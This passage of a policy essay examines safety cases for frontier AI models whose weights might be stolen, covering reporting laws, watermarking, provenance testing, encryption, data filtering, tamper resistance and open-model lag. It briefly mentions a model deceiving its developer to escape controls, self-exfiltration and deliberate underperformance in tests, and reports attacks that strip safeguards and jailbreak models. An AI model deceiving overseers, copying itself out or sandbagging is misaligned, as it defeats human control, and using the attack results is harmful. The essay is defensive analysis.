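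| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thefts count? | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Any exfiltration of weights that amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Is suspicion enough? | No, the developer must have discovered the incident | Yes, if the facts support a reasonable belief | Yes, if the developer suspects with "reasonable likelihood" |
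| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

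Theft alone isn't a reportable incident in either state. A developer could confirm that a foreign intelligence service had a full copy of its best model and have no duty under these incident rules to report it until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer would first have to learn that the injury involved the stolen copy, which it might never do.

The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft doesn't become one until it has caused death or injury. New York accepts a reasonable belief, but the developer must reasonably believe both that the theft happened and that it hurt someone. One exception could cover a model that copies itself out. In both states, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, provided it does so in a way that shows a materially higher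 risk of catastrophe.

New York nearly had a broader rule. An earlier version of the State Senate bill covered theft, unauthorised access and escape of the weights whenever the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law kept that bill's 72-hour deadline but replaced its definition with California's.

Both states do prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that hasn't noticed a theft may be able to rely on that exception, but one that knows about a theft and still tells the public its weights are secure probably can't.

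The European rule is much closer to what a safety case needs. The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" by the model or by an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who opened the weights without transferring them could count. In its first report, the developer may leave out facts it doesn't yet have, as long as it says so. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident can count as resolved while the thief still has the copy, because the developer has to rectify the harm only "if possible".

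The wording is less clear about suspicion. Strictly read, it covers a developer that suspects a link between its model and a breach, and the five days start when the developer learns of the model's involvement. A developer unsure whether any breach had happened could argue that the five days hadn't begun. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

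The public will learn little from reports in either state, because the reports are exempt from public records laws. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. A summary that listed no thefts would be very weak evidence that none had happened, since developers don't have to report a theft that injured nobody.

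### How disclosure has gone in practice

OpenAI told its staff and board about the early 2023 break-in that April, but the public learned of it from a newspaper 15 months later. Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to report it, because the hacker didn't reach the weights and nobody was injured.

Hugging Face itself detected the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents and announced it before OpenAI did. A theft of weights could easily take longer to become public, because the developer may be the only party with any records to check.

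### Reviewing the next models

After a theft, a developer should find and close the thief's route in before putting a more capable model on the same systems. If it can't find the route, it should assume the thief can use it again. It should also test the next model's filters against someone who has spent months practising on the stolen model, because jailbreaks that work on one model often work on its successors.

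Developers should also review failed thefts. The Commission's code treats "near misses", including those involving similar models, as possible grounds for reassessing a developer's whole safety framework. When one company suffers a theft, its competitors should therefore check their own defences, but they can respond to the theft only if they hear about it.

The developer must also raise its estimate of how often thefts happen. Suppose it had assumed one theft every 20 years, and gives that assumption the same weight as 20 years of records showing one theft. If a theft occurs two years later, the estimate becomes two thefts in 22 years, or about 0.09 a year instead of 0.05. With a 90% chance of noticing a theft during the transfer, the claim that the next model's weights are secret would then reach 2% doubt after about two years instead of four. If the theft went unnoticed for months, the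 90% is probably too high as well, and the claim would expire even sooner.

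## Can a stolen copy be found, disabled or made less dangerous?

A developer can't recall stolen weights, but it may be able to trace a copy, stop it from running, make it less useful to the thief, limit its use, or protect the people it could harm. Most of these measures have to be in place before the theft, and some work only if someone notices the theft.

| Measure | Purpose | When it must be in place | Does it work if nobody notices the theft? | Whom it fails against |
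|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic watermark | Trace | Before | No | Thieves who keep the copy private or remove the mark |
| Tests of a model's answers | Trace | After, though some need records from training | Only if the developer routinely tests other people's models | Thieves who keep the copy private |
| Encryption and confidential computing | Disable | Before | Yes | Thieves who get the key or the decrypted weights |
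| Locks built into the weights | Disable | Before | Yes | Possibly thieves who can retrain the model |
| Filtering the training data | Weaken | During training | Yes | Thieves who have the missing data and some skill |
| Training against tampering | Weaken | Before | Yes | Thieves who use attacks it wasn't designed for |
| Denying computing power | Limit use | Before or after | Partly, through routine customer checks | States and others with their own chips |
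| Takedowns and prosecution | Limit use | After | No | Private users, and people the courts can't reach |
| Patching and early access for defenders | Protect targets | Preferably before | Yes | Attackers who find unpatched machines |
| Screening DNA orders | Protect targets | Before an attacker places an order | Yes | Attackers with another source of DNA |

### A hidden mark in the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that can later show where and when a copy was taken. Brown and colleagues create one by slightly changing many weights in a layer, in a pattern that only the developer knows. The mark holds 128 bits, which record the time and the data centre or server. If each server's copy has its own mark, investigators who recover a stolen copy can tell which server to examine.

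In a simple version of this technique, the developer stores one bit by nudging R weights up or down according to a secret pattern. To read the bit, it multiplies each of those weights by +1 or −1, following the same pattern, and adds up the results. Brown and colleagues make each nudge 6σ/√R, where σ measures how widely the layer's weights vary. Together the nudges contribute

R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R,

while the original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R. With 10,000 weights, each one moves by only 6% of σ, yet the mark is six times stronger than the noise.

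Computing the mark for one layer took 0.1 seconds on one AI chip. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, they misread fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. But they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and their fine-tuning was much lighter than what the thief they describe would do. In their compression experiments, repairing a damaged copy took up to 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many, and the compression itself might damage the mark. A thief with copies from two servers could subtract one from the other to see where the marks differ.

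*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that some marks in weights resist removal quite well, but that a thief may still defeat them by combining several kinds of modification or by training a new model on the marked model's answers. No standard test measures how long marks last under realistic combinations of changes.

The developer also needs the stolen weights to read this kind of mark. The developer may get them if someone publishes the copy or the police seize a computer that holds it, but not if the thief only sells access to the model.

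### Recognising a model from its answers

Someone who can only send questions to a suspicious service can still look for signs of the model's origin. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a method that compares unusual mistakes. Unrelated models often give the same correct answer to an exam question, but they are much less likely to share dozens of unpopular wrong answers. The method searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the developer's model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. It then puts each question to the suspect model with the options in several orders and counts the matching answers. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the developer's model matched on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched on 10.

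Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. It identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated ones. The best of four earlier methods identified 19.4% at the same false-positive rate. The new method also worked when they changed a model's instructions and settings. But the largest model had 14 billion weights, and none of the suspect models had been altered to evade the test. Because the questions came from a public exam, a thief could train the copy to answer them differently, which would be harder if the questions were private.

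A 1% false-positive rate is too high for searching a large collection. Suppose a developer tests the 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags for removed safeguards, and exactly one comes from its stolen weights. It should expect about 65 false matches, so the chance that any given match is the stolen model is

0.878 / (0.878 + 65) ≈ 1.3%.

A second test can narrow down the matches. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on. The test measures whether the suspect model is better at predicting texts that came later in the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled its training data, this pattern is not expected in an unrelated model, but it appears in a copy and usually persists after fine-tuning.

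Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match by chance was about 1 in 100 million or lower. At that threshold, a search through 6,500 unrelated models would almost certainly produce no false matches. The test requires the developer to have kept a record of the training order, and it is easiest if the suspect service reports the probability its model assigns to each piece of text.

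They also tested text of unknown origin, such as posts from a social media account. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer must repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. If that part is 1% of a training run that cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, each repetition costs about $780,000.

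A match doesn't prove theft, even if the test is perfectly accurate. Text from a stolen copy looks the same as text that a paying customer got from the hosted service. A suspicious website may be forwarding questions to the developer, as grey-market resellers do. The developer can check for this by sending the site distinctive questions and searching its own logs for them. If the answers match its model but the questions never reach its servers or its partners', a copy becomes more likely. The site might still be running a model distilled from the original's answers, which Zhang and colleagues also count as related.

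None of these methods finds a copy that the thief uses in private, because the developer has no weights to inspect, no service to query and no published text to analyse. The developer could test phishing emails written with the copy, but only if somebody suspects that the developer's model wrote them and sends them in.

### Does encryption survive the theft?

Encryption makes a stored copy useless to anyone without the key, but the machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing does this inside an enclave, a protected part of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read. The enclave gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), RAND recommended this in a 2024 list of 167 security measures.

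Both methods protect the weights from theft, but neither restricts what someone can do with them once they are decrypted. A thief who gets decrypted weights out of the enclave has an ordinary file that can be used on any suitable computer. The same is true of a thief who copies an encrypted file and steals the key later.

*Tessera* (2026) shows that encrypting the model file on disk is not enough, because the weights can be read from memory once they are decrypted. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for running AI outside data centres, the experimenters recovered all the weights of three models from the main memory without exploiting any software flaw. Their proposed defence decrypts the weights only as they enter the AI chip's internal memory. They project that this would use 98.4% of the main memory's maximum speed, so it should slow the model very little. These were small models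 on a device that an attacker can physically hold, so the result doesn't show that data-centre enclaves are equally weak.

Some researchers try to make model weights unusable to a thief who copies them. *LLA* (2025) alters a generative model's weights according to a secret key, and special circuits in the AI chip correct for the changes as the model runs. With the wrong key, the model performs much worse. The protection fails if the thief also gets the key or the original weights.

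Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, train a model to work only when its input contains a pattern derived from a specific piece of hardware. They give it correct labels for images with the pattern and wrong labels for images without it. One model that sorted images into ten categories was 94% accurate with the pattern and 6% accurate without it, which is worse than guessing.

Yang and colleagues' first design failed when an attacker searched for a substitute pattern. After they strengthened it, the same attack reached only 9.25% accuracy. The stronger version's mathematical guarantee covers only limited changes to the input, but a thief can also change the weights. Yang and colleagues found faint traces of the image categories inside the locked model, so retraining might recover its abilities. A thief who controls the original server might also be able to record the pattern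 and reuse it. All this evidence comes from image classifiers far smaller than a frontier language model.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that earlier locks of this kind assume fixed weights and degrade when someone fine-tunes the model. Its design keeps a selected share of the weights in an enclave, so a thief who copies the rest has an incomplete model. *Open Technical Problems* warns that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the hidden share.

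Homomorphic encryption would avoid the weakness because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. The model in Brown and colleagues' example has 1.8 trillion, more than 10,000 times as many.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* also describes chips with the weights permanently built into their circuits. Copying a chip is much harder than copying a file, but the developer still needs a file of the weights to design the chip, and a thief could steal that instead.

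### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, a thief can't recover that knowledge just by removing its refusals. Developers can aim for this by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone cause harm, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on other subjects.

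O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could still reverse the filtering in O'Brien's models for less than $100 of computing. Finding the data and knowing how to use it may be harder than paying for the computing.

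A thief can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a document that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects, prevented this. However, no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included such documents. They note that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model, so this method may add less danger than the test scores suggest. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises to measure knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

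Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of up to 3 billion weights to predict the properties of proteins, with and without data on viruses. Removing the virus data reduced the larger models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, using at most about $80 of computing even for the largest model.

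When the models became 20 times larger, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the computing needed for recovery rose about 30 to 80 times. A model with 1.8 trillion weights is 600 times larger again. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, recovery would cost roughly $28,000 to $47,000. It might cost much more, since the computing needed grew faster than model size in the experiment, though results from protein models may not carry over to language models. An intelligence service could easily afford $50,000, but the novice in the earlier safety case, who has less than $30,000, could not. A criminal could also pay it once and sell the result to many novices.

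*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a figure of about 1/30.

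The figure of 7,000 describes how much the model failed to learn, not how much harder it is for a thief to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford measured restoration directly, their filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after training. They also found that larger models need less retraining as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in one of their tests, so it is unclear how well filtering would protect a frontier model.

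Filtering is harder to use against hacking than against biological weapons, because defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also deprives legitimate customers of useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing information, which someone who stole only the weights would not get.

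Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model so that text on a chosen subject mostly changes a designated set of weights. In its tests on biology, deleting those weights removed more knowledge of the subject than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of general ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge into removable parts of a model after training, which is harder because the knowledge is by then spread through the rest of the model.

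Removable parts could help a developer that offers both a restricted and a public version of a model. In the earlier invented example, Claude Fable 5 had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, so running it on public machines raised the chance of Mythos 5 being stolen from 0.2% to about 1.2%. If the public machines held a version without the dangerous part, the chance of the complete model being stolen would fall back to 0.2%. But hacking ability may be hard to separate this way because it depends on general programming skill.

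### Making the weights resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make a model's refusals survive further training. One safeguard, TAR, trains the model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks. Another, SEAM, alters the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested both against two simple attacks that need no fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a model with 8 billion weights.

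| Set of harmful requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, stronger attack | TAR, no attack | TAR, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, which favours the attacker. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average, so the attack doesn't need a long search. TAR held up better than SEAM, although it failed on 29% of the HarmBench requests even without an attack. Kuo and colleagues developed an additional defence that reduced the success rates by 10–20%, but many remained high. They argue that the safeguards make refusals harder to remove but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

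*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to change a model's structure so that fine-tuning uses more memory and time, while the model still runs normally. This could make it harder for a thief to add a new dangerous ability, but it would not stop the thief from using the abilities the model already has.

A developer should be cautious about citing its own tests of such safeguards. *Open Technical Problems* finds that developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, whereas outside testers usually break them within several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the problem to researchers testing against different attacks and attackers and measuring success differently. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 models. A safety case that relies on tamper resistance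 needs results from outsiders who know how the safeguard works and can choose their own attacks.

### Denying the thief computing power

A thief needs computers to run the model, so cloud companies could check their customers and refuse suspicious ones. This helps less when the thief needs fewer chips. The 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example would fill the memory of 45 chips with 80 gigabytes each. After fourfold compression, it would fit on 12. At $4 per chip per hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the 12 chips would rent for $48 an hour. The model needs some extra memory while it runs, but the order would still be small, and a cloud company could easily mistake it for ordinary business.

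Denying computing power works better against someone who wants to serve thousands of customers or run many copies at once, because they need far more chips. It also works better against newcomers than against states, which have their own data centres, or criminals who run models on hacked cloud servers.

Routine customer checks can work without anyone knowing about a theft, but searching for a particular stolen model requires someone to know, because the cloud company has to be told what to look for. Confidential computing, which protects a developer's weights in a partner's data centre, could also hide a thief's copy because it prevents a cloud company from seeing what its customers run.

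### Takedown requests and prosecution

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including GitHub. But people were also sharing the files through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file can pass it on to others, so there was no central copy to remove. In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for anyone to download under a licence.

Takedowns can still reduce casual use. In the invented example about novices, the total risk crosses the safety case's limit once more than 30% of them can use the copy, so a takedown that keeps the share below 30% prevents the safety case from failing. But the safety case only includes people willing to spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and many of them would probably keep looking after finding a dead link.

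The legal basis for a takedown request may also be uncertain. These requests usually rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether US copyright law protects weights, because an automated training process produces them. A developer can instead argue that the weights are a trade secret. Trade secret law was the basis for the convictions of Linwei Ding that the judge upheld.

Prosecuting the thief doesn't disable the copy. If Ding had given copies of a model to others, his conviction would not have stopped them from using it. Prosecution may deter employees from stealing weights, but it is much less likely to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the country. It also can't begin until somebody discovers the theft.

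### Protecting the targets

Software companies can fix the flaws that a stolen model might exploit, and this works whether or not anyone knows about the theft. It also protects against people who misuse other models or none at all. The earlier formula for expected harm multiplies an attempt's chance of success by its damage, so moderate reductions in both can add up. In the invented example, a copy available to every novice took the assistant's uplift to 240% of the limit. If defences cut the chance of success by a third and the damage by 40%, the result would be

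240% × 2/3 × 0.6 = 96%,

which is just within the limit. With so little evidence on how well such defences work, though, a developer can't assume reductions of this size.

Giving defenders early access to a model lets them look for flaws before attackers can use the same abilities. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. Because the defenders use the same model a thief would, they have a good chance of finding many of the same flaws. But they have a head start only if they get the model before the thief does. If a developer uses a new model internally for months before sharing it, thieves have those months to steal it before defenders get access.

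Defenders must also fix the flaws they find and get the fixes installed. If they find and fix 60% of the flaws that the model could exploit, and 70% of the affected machines get the fixes, only 42% of the openings are closed. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a fix changed, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Early access therefore helps a company with a fast security team much more than a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update.

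For biological risks, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. They can do this without knowing which model the customer used or whether it was stolen. Screening is most useful against novices, who are unlikely to be able to make the DNA themselves. It is less useful against a state with its own laboratories, or against new designs that don't closely resemble anything on the list. Attackers can also choose where to place an order, so if nine in ten companies screen their customers, they may stop far fewer than nine in ten attackers.

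## What can a safety case still claim if the weights may already be gone?

A developer can rarely rule out that someone has copied its weights, and can do little about the copy afterwards. To survive a theft, a safety case needs fallback claims, which are meant to hold even if someone has stolen the weights. The table lists five candidates.

| Fallback claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it | Most plausible for |
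|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model can't cause the harm, even without safeguards and after further training | Tests on a version that experts have retrained as heavily as a thief could | Better tools or training make the copy more capable | Weak models, and harms far beyond today's abilities |
| 2. Only actors who could do the harm anyway could steal and run the model | Staged thefts, and tests of how much the model helps experts | An insider steals the copy, or the thief shares it | Harms that leading states can already cause |
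| 3. Open models already offer the same ability, or soon will | Side-by-side tests on the specific harm | The next open model comes late or lacks the ability | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| 4. The advantage expires before the thief can use it | Measurements of how long an attack takes and how fast the advantage fades | The thief needs days instead of months | Resale, and leaks that take decades |
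| 5. Defences in the world keep the harm tolerable | Measured rates of patching and screening | Targets that nobody has patched, or suppliers that don't screen | Software that updates itself quickly |

### Can the model do the harm at all?

Claim 1 is an inability argument. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a pattern for such arguments, using hacking as its example. It first divides the risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without hacking expertise who uses the model to attack a power grid. The developer needs to test only the easiest combinations, since a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. The developer then chooses practice tasks to stand in for each combination and runs the model on them. It must also give evidence that the model didn't deliberately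 underperform and that the testers got the best performance they could from it.

For a safety case to hold after a theft, the developer must count anyone who might get the copy as an attacker, which may include a state's professional hackers as well as amateurs. The testers must also retrain the model as heavily as a thief could. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for additional training with over 10% of the computing used in the original training. For a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, 10% is about $8 million, and a state could easily spend more.

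The argument also needs a margin for future improvements. Suppose the model becomes dangerous if it can complete 60% of the practice tasks, the retrained version completes 20%, and better tools add ten percentage points a year. The claim then holds for four years. Since nobody can withdraw a stolen copy, the margin has to cover the whole period in which a thief might use it.

AISI warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold start to matter. The models most worth stealing are closest to that threshold. Claim 1 is still useful for harms well beyond a model's abilities, such as the novel weapons that, in February 2026, Anthropic judged its best model unable to help with. The leading developers can no longer make this claim about their best models' ability to find software flaws.

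### What would a capable thief do with the copy?

Claim 2 has three premises. Only highly capable groups can steal the weights, those groups would gain little from them, and they would keep the copy to themselves. (The word "run" in the claim adds little, since a thief can rent enough chips for $48 an hour in the earlier estimate.)

A developer can stage thefts to test the first premise against outsiders. But an employee with access to the weights doesn't need a state's resources, so the premise fails for insiders unless the developer has separate evidence about them.

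The second premise is too loose if it covers only whether an attacker "could do the harm anyway". A state that can already break into ten hospitals a month might break into 200 with a stolen model. The developer should therefore measure how much more an expert team achieves with the model than without it. RAND wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" them, and that applies to a skilled attacker as much as to a novice.

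Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a hastily written post by its own account, gives some reassuring arguments for the third premise. Stolen weights should have limited resale value because open models are only a few months behind, a thief who sold access would lack the chips and scale to match the developer's prices, and the weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how to train a better one. A state that published the copy or sold access to it would also risk a diplomatic row, because the developer could identify the model, for example with a secret passphrase it had trained the model to react to. Banerjee still allows that another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights.

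These are good reasons to expect an intelligence service to keep quiet. They are less convincing for criminals, whose customers want a model without filters or bans and can't buy one from the developer. Banerjee lists the removal of safeguards as a separate reason to steal weights. For a safety case about novices, low resale value helps by weakening the motive to sell, but it also means that anyone who does sell may charge very little.

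Claim 2 is therefore most credible when the thief is a disciplined state that can already cause the harm on a similar scale. The claim stops being credible once that state shares its copy or another thief steals it.

### How far behind are open models?

There is plenty of recent evidence on claim 3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and its researcher Barry does the same for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies ran their own tests. AISI describes its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes its tests in *Assessment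 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
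| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed.

A safety case should assume a longer lag than most of these figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows daily until the next open release. Thieves can also steal a model before its release. If they take it three months early, a lag of six or seven months gives them a head start of nine or ten. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found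 a lag of roughly 4–6 months where the questions were public but 8–10 months where they were private.

An overall lag can also hide large differences between abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could build complete software exploits on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the Z.ai model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

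*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be chance. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models. A developer could therefore be right to use claim 3 for building a single exploit but wrong to use it for a whole attack. Anthropic's figures also don't support the suggestion by rud.is that GLM-5.3 matches Claude Mythos 5, because they compare it with the older Mythos Preview.

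There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of them. That is one evaluation, and AISI cautions against generalising from its own hacking results to other abilities. An open developer could also filter biological knowledge out of its training data and match the frontier in everything else. Claim 3 is therefore weak for biological weapons.

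The words "soon will" make the claim a forecast of other companies' decisions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A longer delay, or a government ban on such releases, would give the thief a longer head start. A developer that estimates an 80% chance of an equally capable open model within six months should also assess the risk if no such model appears in that time.

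### An excuse for one developer

Even when claim 3 is true, it covers only the harm that the stolen copy adds. Suppose criminals using open models cause 100 serious incidents a year at hospitals, and a stolen model would raise that to 102. The model's developer could truthfully tell a regulator that the theft adds little, but hospitals would still face 102 incidents a year.

That background risk may be large. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals could run open models privately and manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. A safety case can use claim 3 to exclude this risk if its promised limit applies only to the harm added by its own model, but not if the limit applies to total harm.

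The claim can also become circular. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous secret models, and thieves steal and publish all five. Each developer can say that its loss added no risk because the other four models are available anyway. All five statements are true, yet there would have been no harm if every developer had kept its weights secret. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only deliberate open releases as a comparison and by assessing stolen models together.

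### Does a head start expire in time?

Claim 4 holds if the advantage the copy gives runs out before the thief can use it. As with a slow leak, the copy's commercial value is more likely to run out in time than its danger, because a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, stays open to attack until somebody fixes it.

AISI describes the time open models take to catch up as preparation time for defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview have used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the same model has that time too, and may need far less of it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired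 and built attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 in computing per version. The attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user loaded a web page. If attackers can exploit the gap between a fix and its delivery, a six-month head start gives them ample time.

A thief's advantage can also outlast the stolen model's lead over open models. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and uses a fivefold speed-up as an example. At that rate, the thief would do 30 months' worth of research in the six months before open models caught up, a gain of two years. Real speed-ups may be much smaller, since research also needs chips for experiments, but the thief would keep any discoveries made with the model.

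Claim 4 therefore applies when the thief wants to sell access or when the leak takes decades, but it is rarely convincing for the harms that safety cases address.

### Defences as a premise

A developer can use claim 5 against any thief, including an undetected one, but the claim relies on defences the developer doesn't run. The evidence has to come from software companies, hospitals and DNA suppliers. If hospitals start installing updates more slowly, that evidence can go out of date without the developer knowing, just as the weights can be stolen without the developer knowing. The case should therefore name a figure that somebody will keep reporting, such as the share of machines that get a critical fix within a week.

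The developer must also avoid counting the same defence twice. A developer whose estimate of the damage from an attack already assumes today's defences can claim a further reduction only for new ones. The Firefox result would count against a case that relied on users getting fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Defences are least reliable against flaws that only the thief has found.

### A model case with two branches

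No single claim covers every thief and every harm, so a developer has to combine several. "Heron" is an invented hosted model that is very good at hacking. Its developer can't use claim 1, because Heron is capable, or claim 4, because an attack takes days. The outline below gives the developer's case, with invented figures.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | The risk that Heron, including any stolen copy, leads to a catastrophic cyberattack stays below 0.1% a year |
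| Branch 1, "not stolen" | Filters, monitoring and bans keep the risk from the hosted service at 0.04% a year |
| Branch 2, "stolen" | A copy adds at most 0.5% a year if a state has it, and 2% if a criminal or an insider does |
| Detection power | Alarms stop 90% of thefts by criminals, 50% by insiders and 10% by states |
| Switch to branch 2 | When the total, with each possible theft weighted by its probability, exceeds 0.1% |
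| Expiry | 18 months after training ends |
| Defeaters | More staged thefts succeed than assumed; a state shares a stolen model; Heron proves further ahead of open models than assumed; patching slows down; new tools make Heron more capable |

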